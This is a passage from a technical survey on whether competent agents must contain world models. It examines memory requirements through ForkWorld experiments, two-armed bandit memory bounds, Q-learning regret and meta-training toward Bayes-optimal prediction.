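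The proof first bounds the probability *w* that the agent takes a bad action at *s*. Correcting this mistake would raise the agent's value by at least ργ^*t* *gw*, and its total loss is at most ε, so *w* is at most ε/(ργ^*t* *g*). The agent therefore nearly always takes a first-domain action at *s* in the first domain and hardly ever does so in the second. Its memory and goal determine its action probabilities, and the goal is the same in both domains, so its memory must differ between them at least as much as its behavior does.

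Yamin and colleagues contrast their theorem with the usual theory of hidden states, which shows that probabilities for the hidden states are enough for optimal control. Their theorem shows that some information about the hidden states is necessary, however the agent updates its memory, though this could be a single bit that tells the two domains apart.

A second theorem is meant to go further and extract what each action would lead to. It uses "probe goals", whose values amount to predictions about the next state. For example, a probe might give a reward of 1 if the next step leads to a certain cell and 0 otherwise, so an action's value is the probability that it leads there. Suppose the agent's memory is enough to work out every action's value for every probe to within ε_val, and the probes cover the predictions of interest to within ε_span. Then there is a decoder that takes the memory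 state and an action and returns the next-state probabilities, with an error of at most 2(ε_val + ε_span).

To see why, suppose two histories leave the agent in the same memory state. The memory gives a single estimate for each probe, and this estimate is close to the true value after both histories, so the two true values must be close to each other. The decoder can therefore pick one history for each memory state and return the probabilities that apply after it.

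This is correct, but its premise is about the memory, not performance. If a memory already contains accurate values for goals like "reach that cell on the next step", concluding that it contains the transition probabilities is only a small step. To be an agent-structure theorem, the argument would also need a proof that success at the probe goals requires such a memory.

### ForkWorld

Yamin and colleagues test both theorems in ForkWorld, a small T-shaped grid. The agent starts at one end of a corridor and reaches a fork after three steps. One arm leads up and the other down, each three steps long. The goal is at the end of one arm, and the agent can see it. In the normal domain, the "up" and "down" buttons work as their names suggest, and in the swapped domain they are reversed. The buttons have no visible effect in the corridor, so the agent can't tell which domain it is in before it reaches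 the fork.

Reaching the correct end gives a reward of 1, reaching the wrong end gives 0, and each step subtracts 0.01. The researchers trained six kinds of neural network for 5,000 episodes each and averaged the results over eight training runs. They also trained a decoder to predict the next cell at the fork from the network's internal activity and its chosen action. The baseline is the error from always predicting the most common next cell.

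| Agent | Success rate | Decoder error at the fork | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Last three positions and two actions | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Recurrent network, positions only | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Recurrent network, positions and actions | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| No memory, but given the domain label | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Recurrent network, given the domain label | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.52 |

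The fifth row is the clearest case of fixed-policy competence. With the label as an input, an agent without memory succeeds every time. Without the label, a deterministic agent with no memory always presses the same button at the fork for a given goal, so it can succeed at most half the time. The trained network did much worse, often hesitating at the fork or going back into the corridor until time ran out. Yamin and colleagues attribute this to contradictory training signals, since the same observation calls for opposite buttons in the two domains. The shortfall below 50% is due to training, because the theorem doesn't prevent a memoryless agent from reaching 50%.

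The networks with memory did far better, though none was perfect. A recurrent network that received the domain label succeeded just as often as the comparable network without it, so the recurrent networks' remaining failures seem to come from the difficulty of training them rather than from not knowing the domain.

The researchers then checked whether a simple classifier could identify the domain from a network's internal activity at the fork. On the first visit, its accuracy was 0.48, no better than chance, for every network tested without the label. On later visits, it was 0.97 to 1.00 for the networks with memory, but 0.50 for the network without it.

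### What the first visit costs

Yamin and colleagues present the separation on later visits as confirming their first theorem, but no agent without the label can meet the theorem's premise in ForkWorld. The environment's rewards are simple enough to check this.

An agent that knows the domain reaches its goal in six steps, which is worth 0.892 after discounting and step penalties. An agent that guesses wrong at the fork moves one cell into the wrong arm, sees its mistake and turns back. It needs eight steps, which are worth 0.855, so it loses about 0.038. Nothing before the fork depends on the domain, so the agent has to choose its first button there with the same probabilities in both domains. If it picks each button with equal probability, it loses 0.019 on average in each domain. If it favors one button, it loses more in one of the domains.

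The theorem requires a loss of less than half of ργ^*t* *g* in both domains. The least harmful mistake at the fork is to wait for one step, which makes *g* about 0.0195. The permitted loss is then at most 0.0095, about half of the smallest loss that an agent without the label can guarantee, so such an agent cannot meet the premise. This also follows without arithmetic, because meeting the premise would require the agent's memory to differ between the domains when it first arrived at the fork, and its history up to that point is the same in both.

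The theorem doesn't cover later visits either. Its first condition requires every near-optimal policy to be at the shared state with probability at least ρ at the chosen time. The informed optimum passes through the fork only once, at step 3, so no later time can satisfy the condition. The networks with memory did store the information they had gathered, but Yamin and colleagues' theorem doesn't imply that they had to.

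The classifier's success on later visits is also weaker evidence of memory than it looks. An efficient agent returns to the fork only after a wrong guess. Because the agents act deterministically in this test, it always makes the same first guess for a given goal, so for each goal it returns in only one of the two domains. If it always tries "up" first, for example, it returns in the swapped domain when its goal is up and in the normal domain when its goal is down. A classifier could therefore infer the domain from the goal alone, which is part of the network's input. The successful agents' behavior is better evidence of memory, since they press a different button on the second visit even though their position and goal are the same.

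The first visit is also a problem for the second theorem, because its premise applies to every history that can occur, including the first arrival at the fork. A probe that returns 1 if pressing "up" leads to the upper cell has a true value of 1 in the normal domain and 0 in the swapped one. The memory at that point is the same in both domains, so any estimate from it is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them. The decoder's data also include first visits, which accounts for some of the error in the table.

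Yamin and colleagues' first theorem does apply when the agent comes across the evidence without having to look for it. Suppose the second cell of the corridor had a red floor in the normal domain and a blue floor in the swapped one. An agent would cross this cell on its way to the fork anyway, so it could match the informed optimum. The bound would then be 1, and the agent's memory at the fork would have to reveal the color it had seen two steps earlier.

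A premise for systems that must explore to identify their environment has to allow for the loss from exploring. In ForkWorld, the theorem's gap *g* is the loss from a single mistake followed by perfect play, which is tiny. Never identifying the domain causes a far larger loss. A deterministic agent without memory never reaches its goal in one of the two domains, so it loses at least 0.89 there. A premise that allowed a loss of 0.1 would include agents that guess once and correct themselves, but still exclude agents that can't learn.

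Sublinear regret is a more general allowance. Suppose the agent plays many episodes of ForkWorld in the same domain and keeps its memory between them. A good learner loses at most 0.038 in the first episode and nothing afterwards, so its average loss goes to zero. Any agent whose average loss goes to zero in both domains must eventually have episodes in each domain where it loses less than 0.0095. Yamin and colleagues' proof applies to those episodes, so the agent's memory differs between the domains even when it first reaches the fork.

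### Bets on what happens next

Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* deals with the first visit differently, by measuring the agent against the best prediction its history allows. After seeing some history, the agent receives a test made up of a sequence of actions and an event that may or may not follow. It bets on whether the event will happen. The environment then carries out the actions, and the agent succeeds if its bet was right.

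If the event has probability *p* given the history, the best bet wins with probability ½ + *m*, where the margin *m* is the distance between *p* and ½. Regret here is the proportion of this best chance that the agent gives up. An agent that makes the worse bet with probability *w* has a regret of

*w* · 4*m*/(1 + 2*m*).

With *p* = 0.75, for example, the better bet wins 75% of the time and the worse one 25%. An agent that always makes the worse bet gives up two thirds of the success it could have had. With *p* = 0.5, both bets are equally good and regret is zero whatever the agent does.

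The theorem about memory concerns pairs of histories that end in the same observation. Suppose that for some test, the event has a probability of at least ½ + γ after one history and at most ½ − γ after the other. (Nayebi uses γ for this minimum margin, not for a discount factor.) The two histories then call for opposite and fairly confident bets. Let *q* be the probability that a randomly drawn pair and test are of this kind and that the agent's memory is the same after both histories. The agent's average regret is then at least

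*q* · *c*(γ)/2, where *c*(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ).

The proof uses the fact that an agent whose memory is the same after both histories must bet with the same probabilities after each. If it bets on the event with probability *x*, it makes the worse bet with probability 1 − *x* after the first history and *x* after the second. These average to ½ whatever *x* is, and each worse bet loses at least *c*(γ).

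With γ = 0.25, *c*(γ) is 1/1.5 ≈ 0.67. If the agent merges such histories in 30% of draws, its regret is at least 0.3 × 0.67/2 = 0.1. Conversely, an agent with an average regret of 0.05 can merge them in at most 15% of draws. The premise therefore allows some errors, whereas Yamin and colleagues require near-optimal performance for every goal in every domain.

This theorem does cover later visits to the fork. At the first visit, with both domains equally likely, the chance that "up" leads to the upper cell is exactly ½, and no bet incurs any regret. At a later visit, the same bet is certain to win for an agent that pressed "up" and moved up before returning, and certain to lose for one that pressed "up" and moved down. An agent whose memory merged these histories would lose half the possible success on such bets. To apply the theorem, a tester would have to arrange for both histories to occur,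 because an agent that had guessed right would not turn back on its own.

The agent has to keep track of hidden facts because the bets are about future observations. Wandering at random was enough for the goals Cifuentes considers, but it doesn't help an agent that has to bet now on what it will see next.

Yes-or-no bets still reveal only which side of ½ a probability is on. Nayebi gives an example in which two environments differ in the probability of a hidden state, which could be 0.6 in one and 0.9 in the other. The best answer to every possible bet is the same in both, so even a perfect record of bets can't distinguish them. As with the bridge, the solution is to vary the alternative. If the agent chooses between betting on the event and a lottery with a known chance of winning, and the tester tries *K* evenly spaced chances, the agent's choices reveal the probability itself. The mean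 squared error of the estimate is at most

2 × (average regret) + 1/(4*K*²).

With ten lotteries and perfect choices, the typical error is at most 0.05. If the choices instead have an average regret of 0.01, it can be as large as 0.15. With only one lottery, even perfect choices allow an error of 0.5, which is no better than always guessing ½.

Nayebi draws further consequences from the result about merged histories. If the environment switches between hidden regimes that call for opposite bets, an agent with low regret must keep track of the regime. Nayebi compares such lasting internal variables to the functional role of emotions, but the theorem requires only that the memory differ between regimes. In another result, if two agents' regret goes to zero on the same tests and neither stores any distinction those tests don't require, their memories must be the same up to relabeling. As in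 Wentworth's theorem, the condition against storing extra information is needed because two agents that kept different extra details could both bet perfectly.

All of these conclusions depend on the choice of tests. Nayebi acknowledges that no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish between situations when none of its goals depend on the difference. The tests also don't measure whether an agent can explore a new environment on its own, which is part of adaptive competence. The tester chooses the histories, the environment carries out actions that the test prescribes, and the agent's bet has no effect on what happens, so an agent could have no regret and still be unable to explore.

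## How much memory learning requires, and what must be stored

A system that has to find out which environment it is in must remember something about its history, but the minimum amounts of memory derived so far are small. Suppose one of two slot-machine arms pays out with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the player knows this but not which arm is which. One bit is enough to record which arm is better, but a player with only one bit of memory will keep going back to the worse arm, because it also needs memory to avoid being misled by unlucky results.

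### From no memory to unlimited memory

A player who always pulls the same arm loses nothing in one environment and 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 of a payout per pull in the other.

With one bit of memory, the player can remember which arm it is on, stay there after a payout and switch after a miss. Under this rule, known as win-stay, lose-shift, the player leaves the good arm after 30% of pulls on it and the bad arm after 70% of pulls on it. In the long run the player switches equally often in each direction, so 70% of all pulls must be on the good arm. The other 30% each lose 0.4, so the average loss is 0.12 per pull in both environments.

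A counter of evidence does better. Points are scored as in the earlier example, where a miss on one arm counts in favor of the other. If the right arm is the good one, each pull gives it a point with probability 0.7, whichever arm the player pulls.

Now arrange 2*k* memory states in a row. The player pulls left in the first *k* states and right in the other *k*, and moves one state toward whichever arm gets the point. At either end of the row, a point that would take it further leaves it where it is. In the long run, moves between any two neighboring states balance, so the player visits each state *r* = 7/3 times as often as its left-hand neighbor. It therefore visits each state in the right half *r*^*k* times as often as the one *k* places to its left. Adding up these pairs, the player is on the good arm *r*^*k* times as often as on the bad one and loses

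0.4/(*r*^*k* + 1) per pull.

With *k* = 1 this is win-stay, lose-shift. With *k* = 5 the counter has ten states, *r*^5 is about 69.2, and the loss is about 0.0057 per pull.

If the counter has no upper or lower limit, the average total loss is finite. Suppose the player starts with a tie and tosses a coin whenever the score is tied. The good arm's lead rises by one point with probability 0.7 and falls by one with probability 0.3, so it grows by 0.4 per pull on average, and the player makes an average of 1/0.4 = 2.5 pulls at a tie. Half of those, or 1.25, are on the bad arm. The player also pulls the bad arm whenever the good arm is behind. The chance that the lead ever falls one point below its starting level is 3/7, so the player makes an average of 2.5 × 3/7 pulls with the good arm one point behind, 2.5 × (3/7)² with it two points behind, and so on, for a total of 1.875. Over its whole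 life, the player therefore makes an average of 3.125 bad pulls and loses an average of 3.125 × 0.4 = 1.25 payouts.

| Player | Memory states | Long-run loss per pull | Loss over a million pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed arm | 1 | 0 or 0.4 | 0 or 400,000 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2 | 0.12 | about 120,000 |
| Ten-state counter | 10 | 0.0057 | about 5,700 |
| 32-state counter | 32 | 0.0000005 | less than 2 |
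| Unbounded counter | unlimited | 0 | 1.25 |

The 32-state counter needs only five bits. It loses at most 1.25 payouts while finding the good arm and about half a payout through later runs of bad luck. For a trillion pulls, 64 states keep the total loss below 2 payouts. Each additional pair of states divides the long-run loss by about 7/3, so the number of states needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of pulls.

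The extra states store confidence in the leading arm. Each point of lead multiplies the odds in favor of that arm by 7/3, where on the earlier machines it doubled them, so the unbounded counter stores the exact posterior in the form of a lead. The finite counters store it only up to a maximum lead, and win-stay, lose-shift retains almost none of it.

### The best that finite memory can do

Herbert Robbins posed the two-armed problem in 1952 and later added a limit on memory. Cover and Hellman (1970), in *The Two-Armed-Bandit Problem With Time-Invariant Finite Memory*, found the exact limit for a player with *m* memory states and rules that never change. For the arms used here, with both environments equally likely, the share of pulls on the good arm can't exceed

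*r*^(*m* − 1)/(*r*^(*m* − 1) + 1).

For two states the limit is 0.7, so win-stay, lose-shift is the best possible. For ten states the limit corresponds to a loss of about 0.0002 per pull, compared with 0.0057 for the simple counter.

The proof compares how often the player is in a given memory state in the two environments. A single observation can be at most *r* times as likely in one environment as in the other, which limits how well the player can use memory to tell them apart. In the general result, *r* is the largest such ratio that the arms allow. For two coins with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.501, the ratio is only about 1.002, so even a player with 500 memory states can give the better coin no more than about 73% of the tosses.

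Cover and Hellman also describe a player who comes as close to the limit as desired. In the eight middle states of a ten-state memory, it pulls an arm at random and moves one step toward that arm's end if the arm pays. In the two end states, it nearly always pulls the arm it favors and tries the other with a tiny probability. It leaves an end state only when the other arm pays, so it spends almost all its time at the two ends. The smaller the probability of trying the other arm, the closer the player gets to the limit. If that probability is zero, the player gets stuck at the first end it reaches and does far worse, so no player attains the limit.

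This design has long waits between moves, and Cover and Hellman left open which finite-memory player is best for a fixed number of pulls. The simple counter performs nearly as well anyway. *How memory architecture affects learning in a simple POMDP* (2021) studies a two-column version of the counter and finds that no policy with one bit less memory can do better.

### Why finite memory never stops losing

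Every finite player in the table has a positive long-run loss in at least one environment. A cleverer design cannot avoid this as long as its rules stay the same.

Suppose the player has finitely many memory states. Its current state determines the probability of pulling each arm. The state, the arm and the result then determine the probabilities for the next state. Each arm can succeed or fail in both environments, so every sequence of results possible in one is also possible in the other. If the player can move from one memory state to another in the first environment, it can make the same move in the second, though with a different probability.

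A set of memory states is closed if the player can never leave it. Because the same moves are possible in both environments, both have the same closed sets. A player with finitely many states eventually enters a closed set that contains no smaller one, and then spends a positive share of its time in every state of that set. Take any such set that the player can reach.

- If some state in the set ever pulls left, the player goes on pulling left for a positive share of the time. Its loss grows in proportion to the number of pulls if the right arm is the good one.
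- If no state in the set pulls left, the player pulls right forever and loses 0.4 per pull if the left arm is the good one.

The player has a positive chance of entering this set in both environments, so its expected regret is linear in at least one of them.

Liu and Halpern (2020), in *Bounded Rationality in Las Vegas*, prove a version for any number of arms. For almost any list of payout probabilities and any finite-state player, including one that acts at random, some assignment of those probabilities to the arms gives the player linear regret. They also point out that enough states can make the average loss as small as desired.

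The exceptions show that noise is essential to the result. If the good arm gives a reward every time, a player who stays on an arm until it fails to give one will eventually find the good arm and never leave it. The problem is just as easy with two arms if one never gives a reward, because a single reward identifies the good arm. In ForkWorld, one press of a button at the fork likewise revealed the domain with certainty, so one bit was enough to store the answer permanently. With noisy evidence, a long enough run of bad luck can undo any finite record of past success unless the player stops responding to new evidence, in which case it may be stuck on the wrong arm.

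### A clock is also memory

The proof fails if the rules can change with time. Cover and Hellman report that Thomas Cover found a solution with time-varying rules in 1968. The player remembers only the last two pulls and their results, but it also knows how many pulls it has made. Its share of pulls on the better arm tends to 1, whatever the two payout probabilities are.

A similar rule for the arms used here needs only two bits and a clock. One bit stores which arm is the current favorite. The player occasionally tests the other arm, and the second bit records whether any pull in the test has gone unrewarded. If every pull is rewarded, that arm becomes the favorite. The tests gradually get longer, with the *n*th lasting about log *n*/log(1/0.7) pulls, and after the *n*th test the player pulls its favorite *n* times.

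In the thousandth test, the challenger must pay out 19 times in a row. The good arm does this about once in 880 attempts and the bad arm about once in 8.6 billion. The good arm's chance of passing shrinks slowly enough that it is certain to pass some later test. The bad arm's chance shrinks so fast that it displaces the good arm only finitely many times. The share of pulls spent on tests also tends to zero, so the regret is sublinear.

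Such rules rely mainly on the clock, which determines how strict each test is. *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2023) objects that they don't count the clock as part of the memory used. Counting to *n* takes about log₂ *n* bits, or 20 bits for a million pulls. That is four times the 5 bits used by the 32-state counter, which has no clock and loses less than 2 payouts over the same period.

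Lyu and Huang (2026), in *Memory–Batch Trade-offs in Lipschitz Bandits*, study a player with one bit of memory that chooses from a continuous range of actions, like the settings of a dial, where neighboring settings give similar rewards. If the player can vary when it runs its tests, its regret is close to the best that unlimited memory allows. It stores each test result in its bit, plays its current best setting once if the bit is 0 and twice if it is 1, and then erases the bit. The next test starts one round later after a 1 than after a 0, so the player can recover the erased result from the round number. If the testing times are fixed in advance, one bit leaves the player only two possible settings at each round, and its regret grows linearly with the number of rounds. Lyu and Huang warn that their result does not limit total physical storage, since the round number carries the information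 that the bit no longer holds.

If a system can use the time to store what it has learned, a structure theorem about memory has to count the time as part of the system's memory state. It has to count chalk arrows that a robot leaves at junctions for the same reason.

### What this does to the competence premise

No finite lookup table can achieve sublinear regret over an unlimited run. A table with a row for each full history eventually runs out of rows and has to play a default arm, which is the wrong arm in one of the two environments. A table whose rows are memory states is a finite-state player, which the proof covers. The earlier conclusion that adaptive competence can't rule out lookup tables therefore holds for infinite tables, but for finite tables only when the run has a fixed length.

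The same argument excludes every physical system. A computer with 16 gigabytes of storage has at most 2 to the power of 128 billion memory states, and that storage must also hold its internal clock. Its regret on the two arms is therefore linear in at least one environment, however slowly the loss adds up. A theorem that assumed sublinear regret under noisy evidence would be true of physical systems only because none of them satisfies its premise. The premise was empty in the same way for classes of environments with traps.

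A usable premise must set a finite horizon or allow a small average loss. For example, it might require a system to lose at most 2 payouts over a million pulls in each environment. The 32-state counter meets this requirement, but the ten-state counter and the simpler players do not.

But when the horizon is finite, a finite table can also meet the requirement by having a row for every possible sequence of results. Over a million pulls, that table would need about 2^1,000,000 rows, whereas the counter needs only 64 entries, one for each combination of memory state and point. Altair's limit on a policy's length would exclude the large table and keep the counter, so the finite horizon has to be combined with the length limit. The counter's 64 entries are also a kind of table, but one that works only by carrying a running summary of the evidence.

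### Learning a lot while holding little

With more than two options, a system can learn much more during its life than it holds in memory at any one time. *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies slot machines with *K* arms. A player that can update its memory after every pull needs only on the order of log *T* bits to keep its regret over *T* pulls near the best possible order, √(*KT*).

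In the hard case that Huang and colleagues construct, the player still has to learn which arms are good, which amounts to on the order of *K* bits. Half the arms pay half the time and the rest never pay. Any of the good arms might pay slightly more often than the others, so a player who wants low regret in every such environment has to try each good arm about *T*/*K* times. Pulling the bad arms that often would make its regret too high. Someone who saw only how often the player pulled each arm could therefore tell which arms were good.

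A player with little memory gathers this information a little at a time. It compares its current best arm with a few challengers, keeps the winner and forgets the rest. With *W* bits of memory, it must be able to revise its plan *B* times, where *B* is at least on the order of *K*/*W*, because only *W* bits can pass from one stage to the next. Frequent revisions let the player reuse the same few bits.

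A learner's memory at one moment can therefore contain much less than the learner has found out. The data-processing bound of the previous section still holds, since the final policy "pull arm 17" contains only log₂ *K* bits. But low regret doesn't imply that the system ever held a full description of the arms.

The memory needed for low regret also depends on whether the environment reacts to the system's choices. Peng and Rubinstein (2023), in *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning*, consider a system that follows one of *n* experts on each of *T* days and then learns how well all of them did. They measure regret against the best single expert in hindsight. If the experts' results don't depend on the system's choices, the lowest regret achievable with storage *S* is about √(*nT*/*S*), ignoring logarithmic factors. Storing a hundredth as much raises the regret about tenfold.

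Peng and Rubinstein prove that sublinear regret against an adversary that can respond to the system's past choices requires about √*n* units of storage for *n* experts, or about 100 units for 10,000 experts. *Lookahead identification in adversarial bandits* (2026) finds that sublinear regret is also possible with much less memory than a full record would take when the system sees only the result of the option it chose. Such results don't contradict the impossibility proof, because they fix the horizon *T* in advance and let the memory grow with *T*, usually as a power of log *T*.

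### A learner with no transition table

The environments differ in only one fact, so the counter's memory contains everything there is to know about the two arms. In richer environments, we can ask what kind of information a learner has to store. In *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018) analyze a learner that never stores where its actions lead.

The setting has *S* visible states and *A* actions. Each episode lasts *H* steps and then starts afresh, so no mistake is permanent. For each step of the episode, each state and each action, the learner stores a value, which estimates the total reward still to come, and a count of how often it has tried that action there. It works as follows:

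1. Set every value to *H*, the highest total reward possible, and every count to zero.
2. In each state, take the action with the highest value.
3. Add 1 to the count for that action. Then move its value toward the reward just received, plus the highest value available in the next state, plus a bonus.

The bonus shrinks like 1/√*t*, where *t* is the count. It keeps the values of rarely tried actions high, so the learner tries them again until it has good evidence. The new target gets a weight of (*H* + 1)/(*H* + *t*). With *H* = 50, this weight is still about one half on the 51st visit, whereas in an ordinary average it would be 1/51. Recent targets get more weight because the early ones relied on poor estimates of later rewards.

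Jin and colleagues prove that total regret over *T* steps is at most on the order of √(*H*⁴*SAT*), up to logarithmic factors, and a more careful bonus reduces *H*⁴ to *H*³. No learner can do better than the order of √(*H*²*SAT*). According to *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), a later model-free algorithm called UCB-Advantage reaches this limit up to logarithmic factors. A model-free algorithm doesn't explicitly estimate how the environment responds to actions.

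The result depends on the bonuses. A common alternative, taking the best-looking action most of the time and a random one now and then, can need on the order of *A*^(*H*/2) steps to find a good policy, which is about 10^15 with *A* = 4 actions and episodes of *H* = 50 steps. *Provably Efficient and Agile Randomized Q-Learning* (2025) presents an algorithm that explores by randomizing its value estimates instead of using bonuses. Its regret grows only like a power of log *T* when the best action in each state is clearly better than the others.

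Suppose the delivery robot works in a city of 1,000 junctions, with 4 directions at each junction and 50 moves per delivery. The model-free learner stores a value table with *S* · *A* · *H* = 200,000 entries and the same number of counts. The model-based algorithms that Jin and colleagues use for comparison store the probability of every next state, which takes *S*² · *A* · *H* = 200 million entries. They also need on the order of *S*²*A* operations per step, or 4 million in this city, while the model-free learner needs a roughly constant number.

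This comparison assumes that any move can lead to any junction and that the probabilities can change as the delivery progresses. In a real city, a move might have only four possible outcomes, with the same probabilities throughout the delivery. A model listing those outcomes would have 16,000 entries, far fewer than the value table. A learner can have low regret without a model, and this saves a great deal of space in some environments but not in all.

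The value table still contains information about the city. For each move, the learned value approximates the immediate reward plus the average value of the next junction, weighted by the probability of arriving there. Each move therefore gives one equation for 999 unknown probabilities, so many different cities fit the same table. Suppose a right turn sometimes leads to the bank and sometimes to the bakery, and both are three blocks from the robot's destination. The turn has the same value however the probability is divided between them. The robot can be an excellent courier for this destination without storing anything that would let it predict where the turn leads.

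### Why many goals change the answer

If the next order is for the bakery, the old value table is nearly useless. A robot with a transition table could compute a new route, while the model-free robot has to start learning again. The model-free robot could keep a separate value table for each destination, but together those tables would contain much more information than a single table.

Suppose each goal is to finish the delivery at a particular junction, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. On the last move, the value of turning right is the probability that the turn leads to that junction. Accurate value tables for all 1,000 destinations therefore list every transition probability for the last move. If these probabilities stay the same throughout the delivery, the system has a complete transition table, although nobody designed it to have one. Richens and colleagues recover transition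 probabilities from choices among many goals for much the same reason.

With a thousand goals, storing value tables also no longer saves space. A thousand tables of 200,000 entries contain 200 million numbers, as many as the largest transition table above. Each further goal requires another value table of 200,000 entries but adds nothing to the transition table.

How much experience a system needs also depends on which goals it must be ready for. In reward-free exploration, the system explores without any reward and must then perform well on any reward it is given. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proved that this takes at least on the order of *S*²*AH*²/ε² episodes, where ε is the permitted loss, and left open whether a smaller set of rewards chosen in advance would require as many. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen,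 2026) raises the bound for arbitrary rewards to *S*²*AH*³/ε² when the transition probabilities can change from step to step, which matches the best known algorithms up to logarithmic factors.

For a single reward, or a moderately large collection fixed in advance, the leading term is only *SAH*³/ε², so having many goals does not by itself require much more exploration. A reward chosen afterwards might favor exactly the transitions whose probabilities the system has overestimated, so that many small errors add up, whereas rewards fixed beforehand can't be chosen to exploit those errors. These figures measure episodes of experience rather than storage, but the additional factor of *S* again reflects the difference between knowing what matters for certain goals and knowing the whole transition table.

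None of this requires the system to plan. A robot with 1,000 value tables has all the transition probabilities in its memory but never uses them to work out a route. It looks up the table for its current destination and takes the move with the highest value. It has neither the search process nor the separate world model of Wentworth's conjecture. The robot is in one respect a stronger example than AIQI, the universal learner without an explicit model, because AIQI has unlimited computation while Q-learning runs on an ordinary computer.

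Flint's suggestion that efficiency might force a system to separate modeling from planning gains support as the number of goals grows. Suppose the robot must also handle every ordered list of five destinations. There are about 10^15 such lists, too many to store a separate value table for each. A single transition table and a procedure for computing routes would cover them all. So would a set of value tables for single destinations, used one after another, at least when the robot only has to visit the junctions in the given order. A proof that the system must have a planner would have to rule out such shortcuts, and low regret in unknown environments does not rule them out by itself.

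## Networks trained on many tasks and Bayes-optimal behavior

People designed all the learners in the previous section. Meta-training instead produces a learner by training one network on many tasks drawn from a distribution until it adapts well to each. Assuming that a learner is Bayes-optimal requires specifying a prior, and here that prior is the task distribution.

### From an average loss to a prior

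Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why meta-training should lead to Bayes-optimal behavior. Training repeats a simple cycle:

1. Draw a task θ with probability P(θ), and reset the network's memory to a fixed starting state.
2. Run the network on the task for a set number of steps, without telling it θ.
3. Compute a loss from what happened, such as the total reward with a minus sign.
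4. After many such episodes, adjust the weights to lower the average loss.

With enough episodes, the average loss of a policy π comes close to

L(π) = Σ_θ P(θ) × (expected loss of π on task θ).

If the loss is negative reward, minimizing L(π) means maximizing expected reward on a task drawn from P. A policy that achieves this maximum is by definition Bayes-optimal for the prior P, so a network that reaches the lowest possible average loss must behave Bayes-optimally.

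The network never receives θ, which would serve as a domain index, so it must infer the task from the history.

Predicting coin tosses is the simplest example. In each episode, the coin has a new probability of heads, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The network predicts every toss, and its loss is −log of the probability it gave to the actual result. Suppose training runs for 6 million episodes. About 3 million of them begin with heads. Of those, about 2 million continue with another head and 1 million with a tail, because coins that favor heads are more likely to start with one. The network's memory and input are the same in all 3 million cases, so it must give the same probability *p* of heads in all of them. Its total loss on the second toss, in millions, is

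−2 log *p* − log(1 − *p*),

which is lowest at *p* = 2/3.

The same reasoning works for longer histories. After *h* heads in *n* tosses, the prediction with the lowest loss is

∫ θ^(*h* + 1)(1 − θ)^(*n* − *h*) dθ / ∫ θ^*h*(1 − θ)^(*n* − *h*) dθ = (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The denominator is the share of episodes that begin with this particular sequence, and the numerator is the share that begin with it and continue with another head. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the network should predict heads with probability 8/12, or about 0.67. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would give the same answer, although nobody computes a posterior during training. Among the episodes that share a history, each kind of coin turns up as often as Bayes' rule says it should, and the network only has to fit the frequencies. Once training is over, the weights stay fixed and all the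 updating happens in the network's memory.

The choice of loss matters as much as the choice of tasks. Ortega and colleagues show that a network becomes a Thompson sampler if it learns to predict the actions of an expert who knows θ and takes the right action at each step. With the two slot machines on which each point of lead doubles the odds, when one arm is a point ahead, a network trained by imitation pulls it two thirds of the time, whereas a Bayes-optimal player with an even prior always pulls it. Training for Bayes-optimality is harder because nobody has the optimal policy to copy, so the network has to improve its policy gradually while generating its own episodes.

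### What an optimal predictor has to remember

The argument so far concerns only behavior, but Ortega and colleagues also make a claim about structure. They claim that the network's memory tracks a sufficient statistic of the history, a summary that keeps everything relevant to the task. For the coin, the numbers of heads and tails are enough, so heads-tails and tails-heads lead to the same memory state in the smallest machine that predicts optimally.

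Part of this claim follows directly from exactly optimal prediction. Two histories of the same length with different numbers of heads require different predictions, so the network's memory must differ between them. Histories of different lengths can require the same prediction, such as ½ both before any tosses and after one head and one tail. But if the next toss is a head, the predictions must become 2/3 and 3/5 respectively, so the memory must already have been different. As long as at least two tosses remain, someone who knew how the network worked could therefore read the numbers of heads and tails from its memory. These numbers determine the whole posterior over the coin's bias, so for this task, optimal behavior implies that the network contains the information in the posterior.

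A network that predicts coin tosses optimally may store more than the numbers of heads and tails. After 20 tosses there are 21 possible numbers of heads but 1,048,576 possible sequences, and a network with a separate memory state for each sequence could predict just as well. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that the training loss does not favor the machine with the fewest memory states, and that different training runs can produce different machines. They trained a small recurrent network, which carries a memory state from one step to the next, on 100,000 sequences of ten tosses. A plot of its memory states closely resembled the grid of head and tail counts that the theory predicts.

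### Mikulik and colleagues' simulation test

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested both claims on 14 tasks for which they could compute the Bayes-optimal solution. In ten, the network predicted coin tosses, rolls of a three-sided die, or numbers from exponential or normal distributions. In the other four, it played two-armed slot machines with unknown payouts. Every episode lasted 20 steps. The researchers trained ten networks per task. Each was an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, with a memory state of 64 numbers for the prediction tasks and 512 for the slot machines.

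On the prediction tasks, they gave a trained network and the Bayes-optimal predictor the same observations and measured how far apart their predictions were. On the slot machine tasks they compared rewards, because several policies can be optimal. The differences were negligible on all 14 tasks. The networks' behavior also stayed close to optimal when episodes ran for 30 steps, although training episodes had never gone beyond 20.

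To compare structure, Mikulik and colleagues used the computer science notion of simulation. Machine M simulates machine N if a fixed translation from N's states to M's states keeps the two in step. This means that, given the same inputs, M always moves to the translation of N's new state and gives the same output. If each machine simulates the other, they perform the same computation. Real networks can only meet this standard approximately, so the researchers trained a second network on 500 episodes to translate the states and measured its errors on 500 others.

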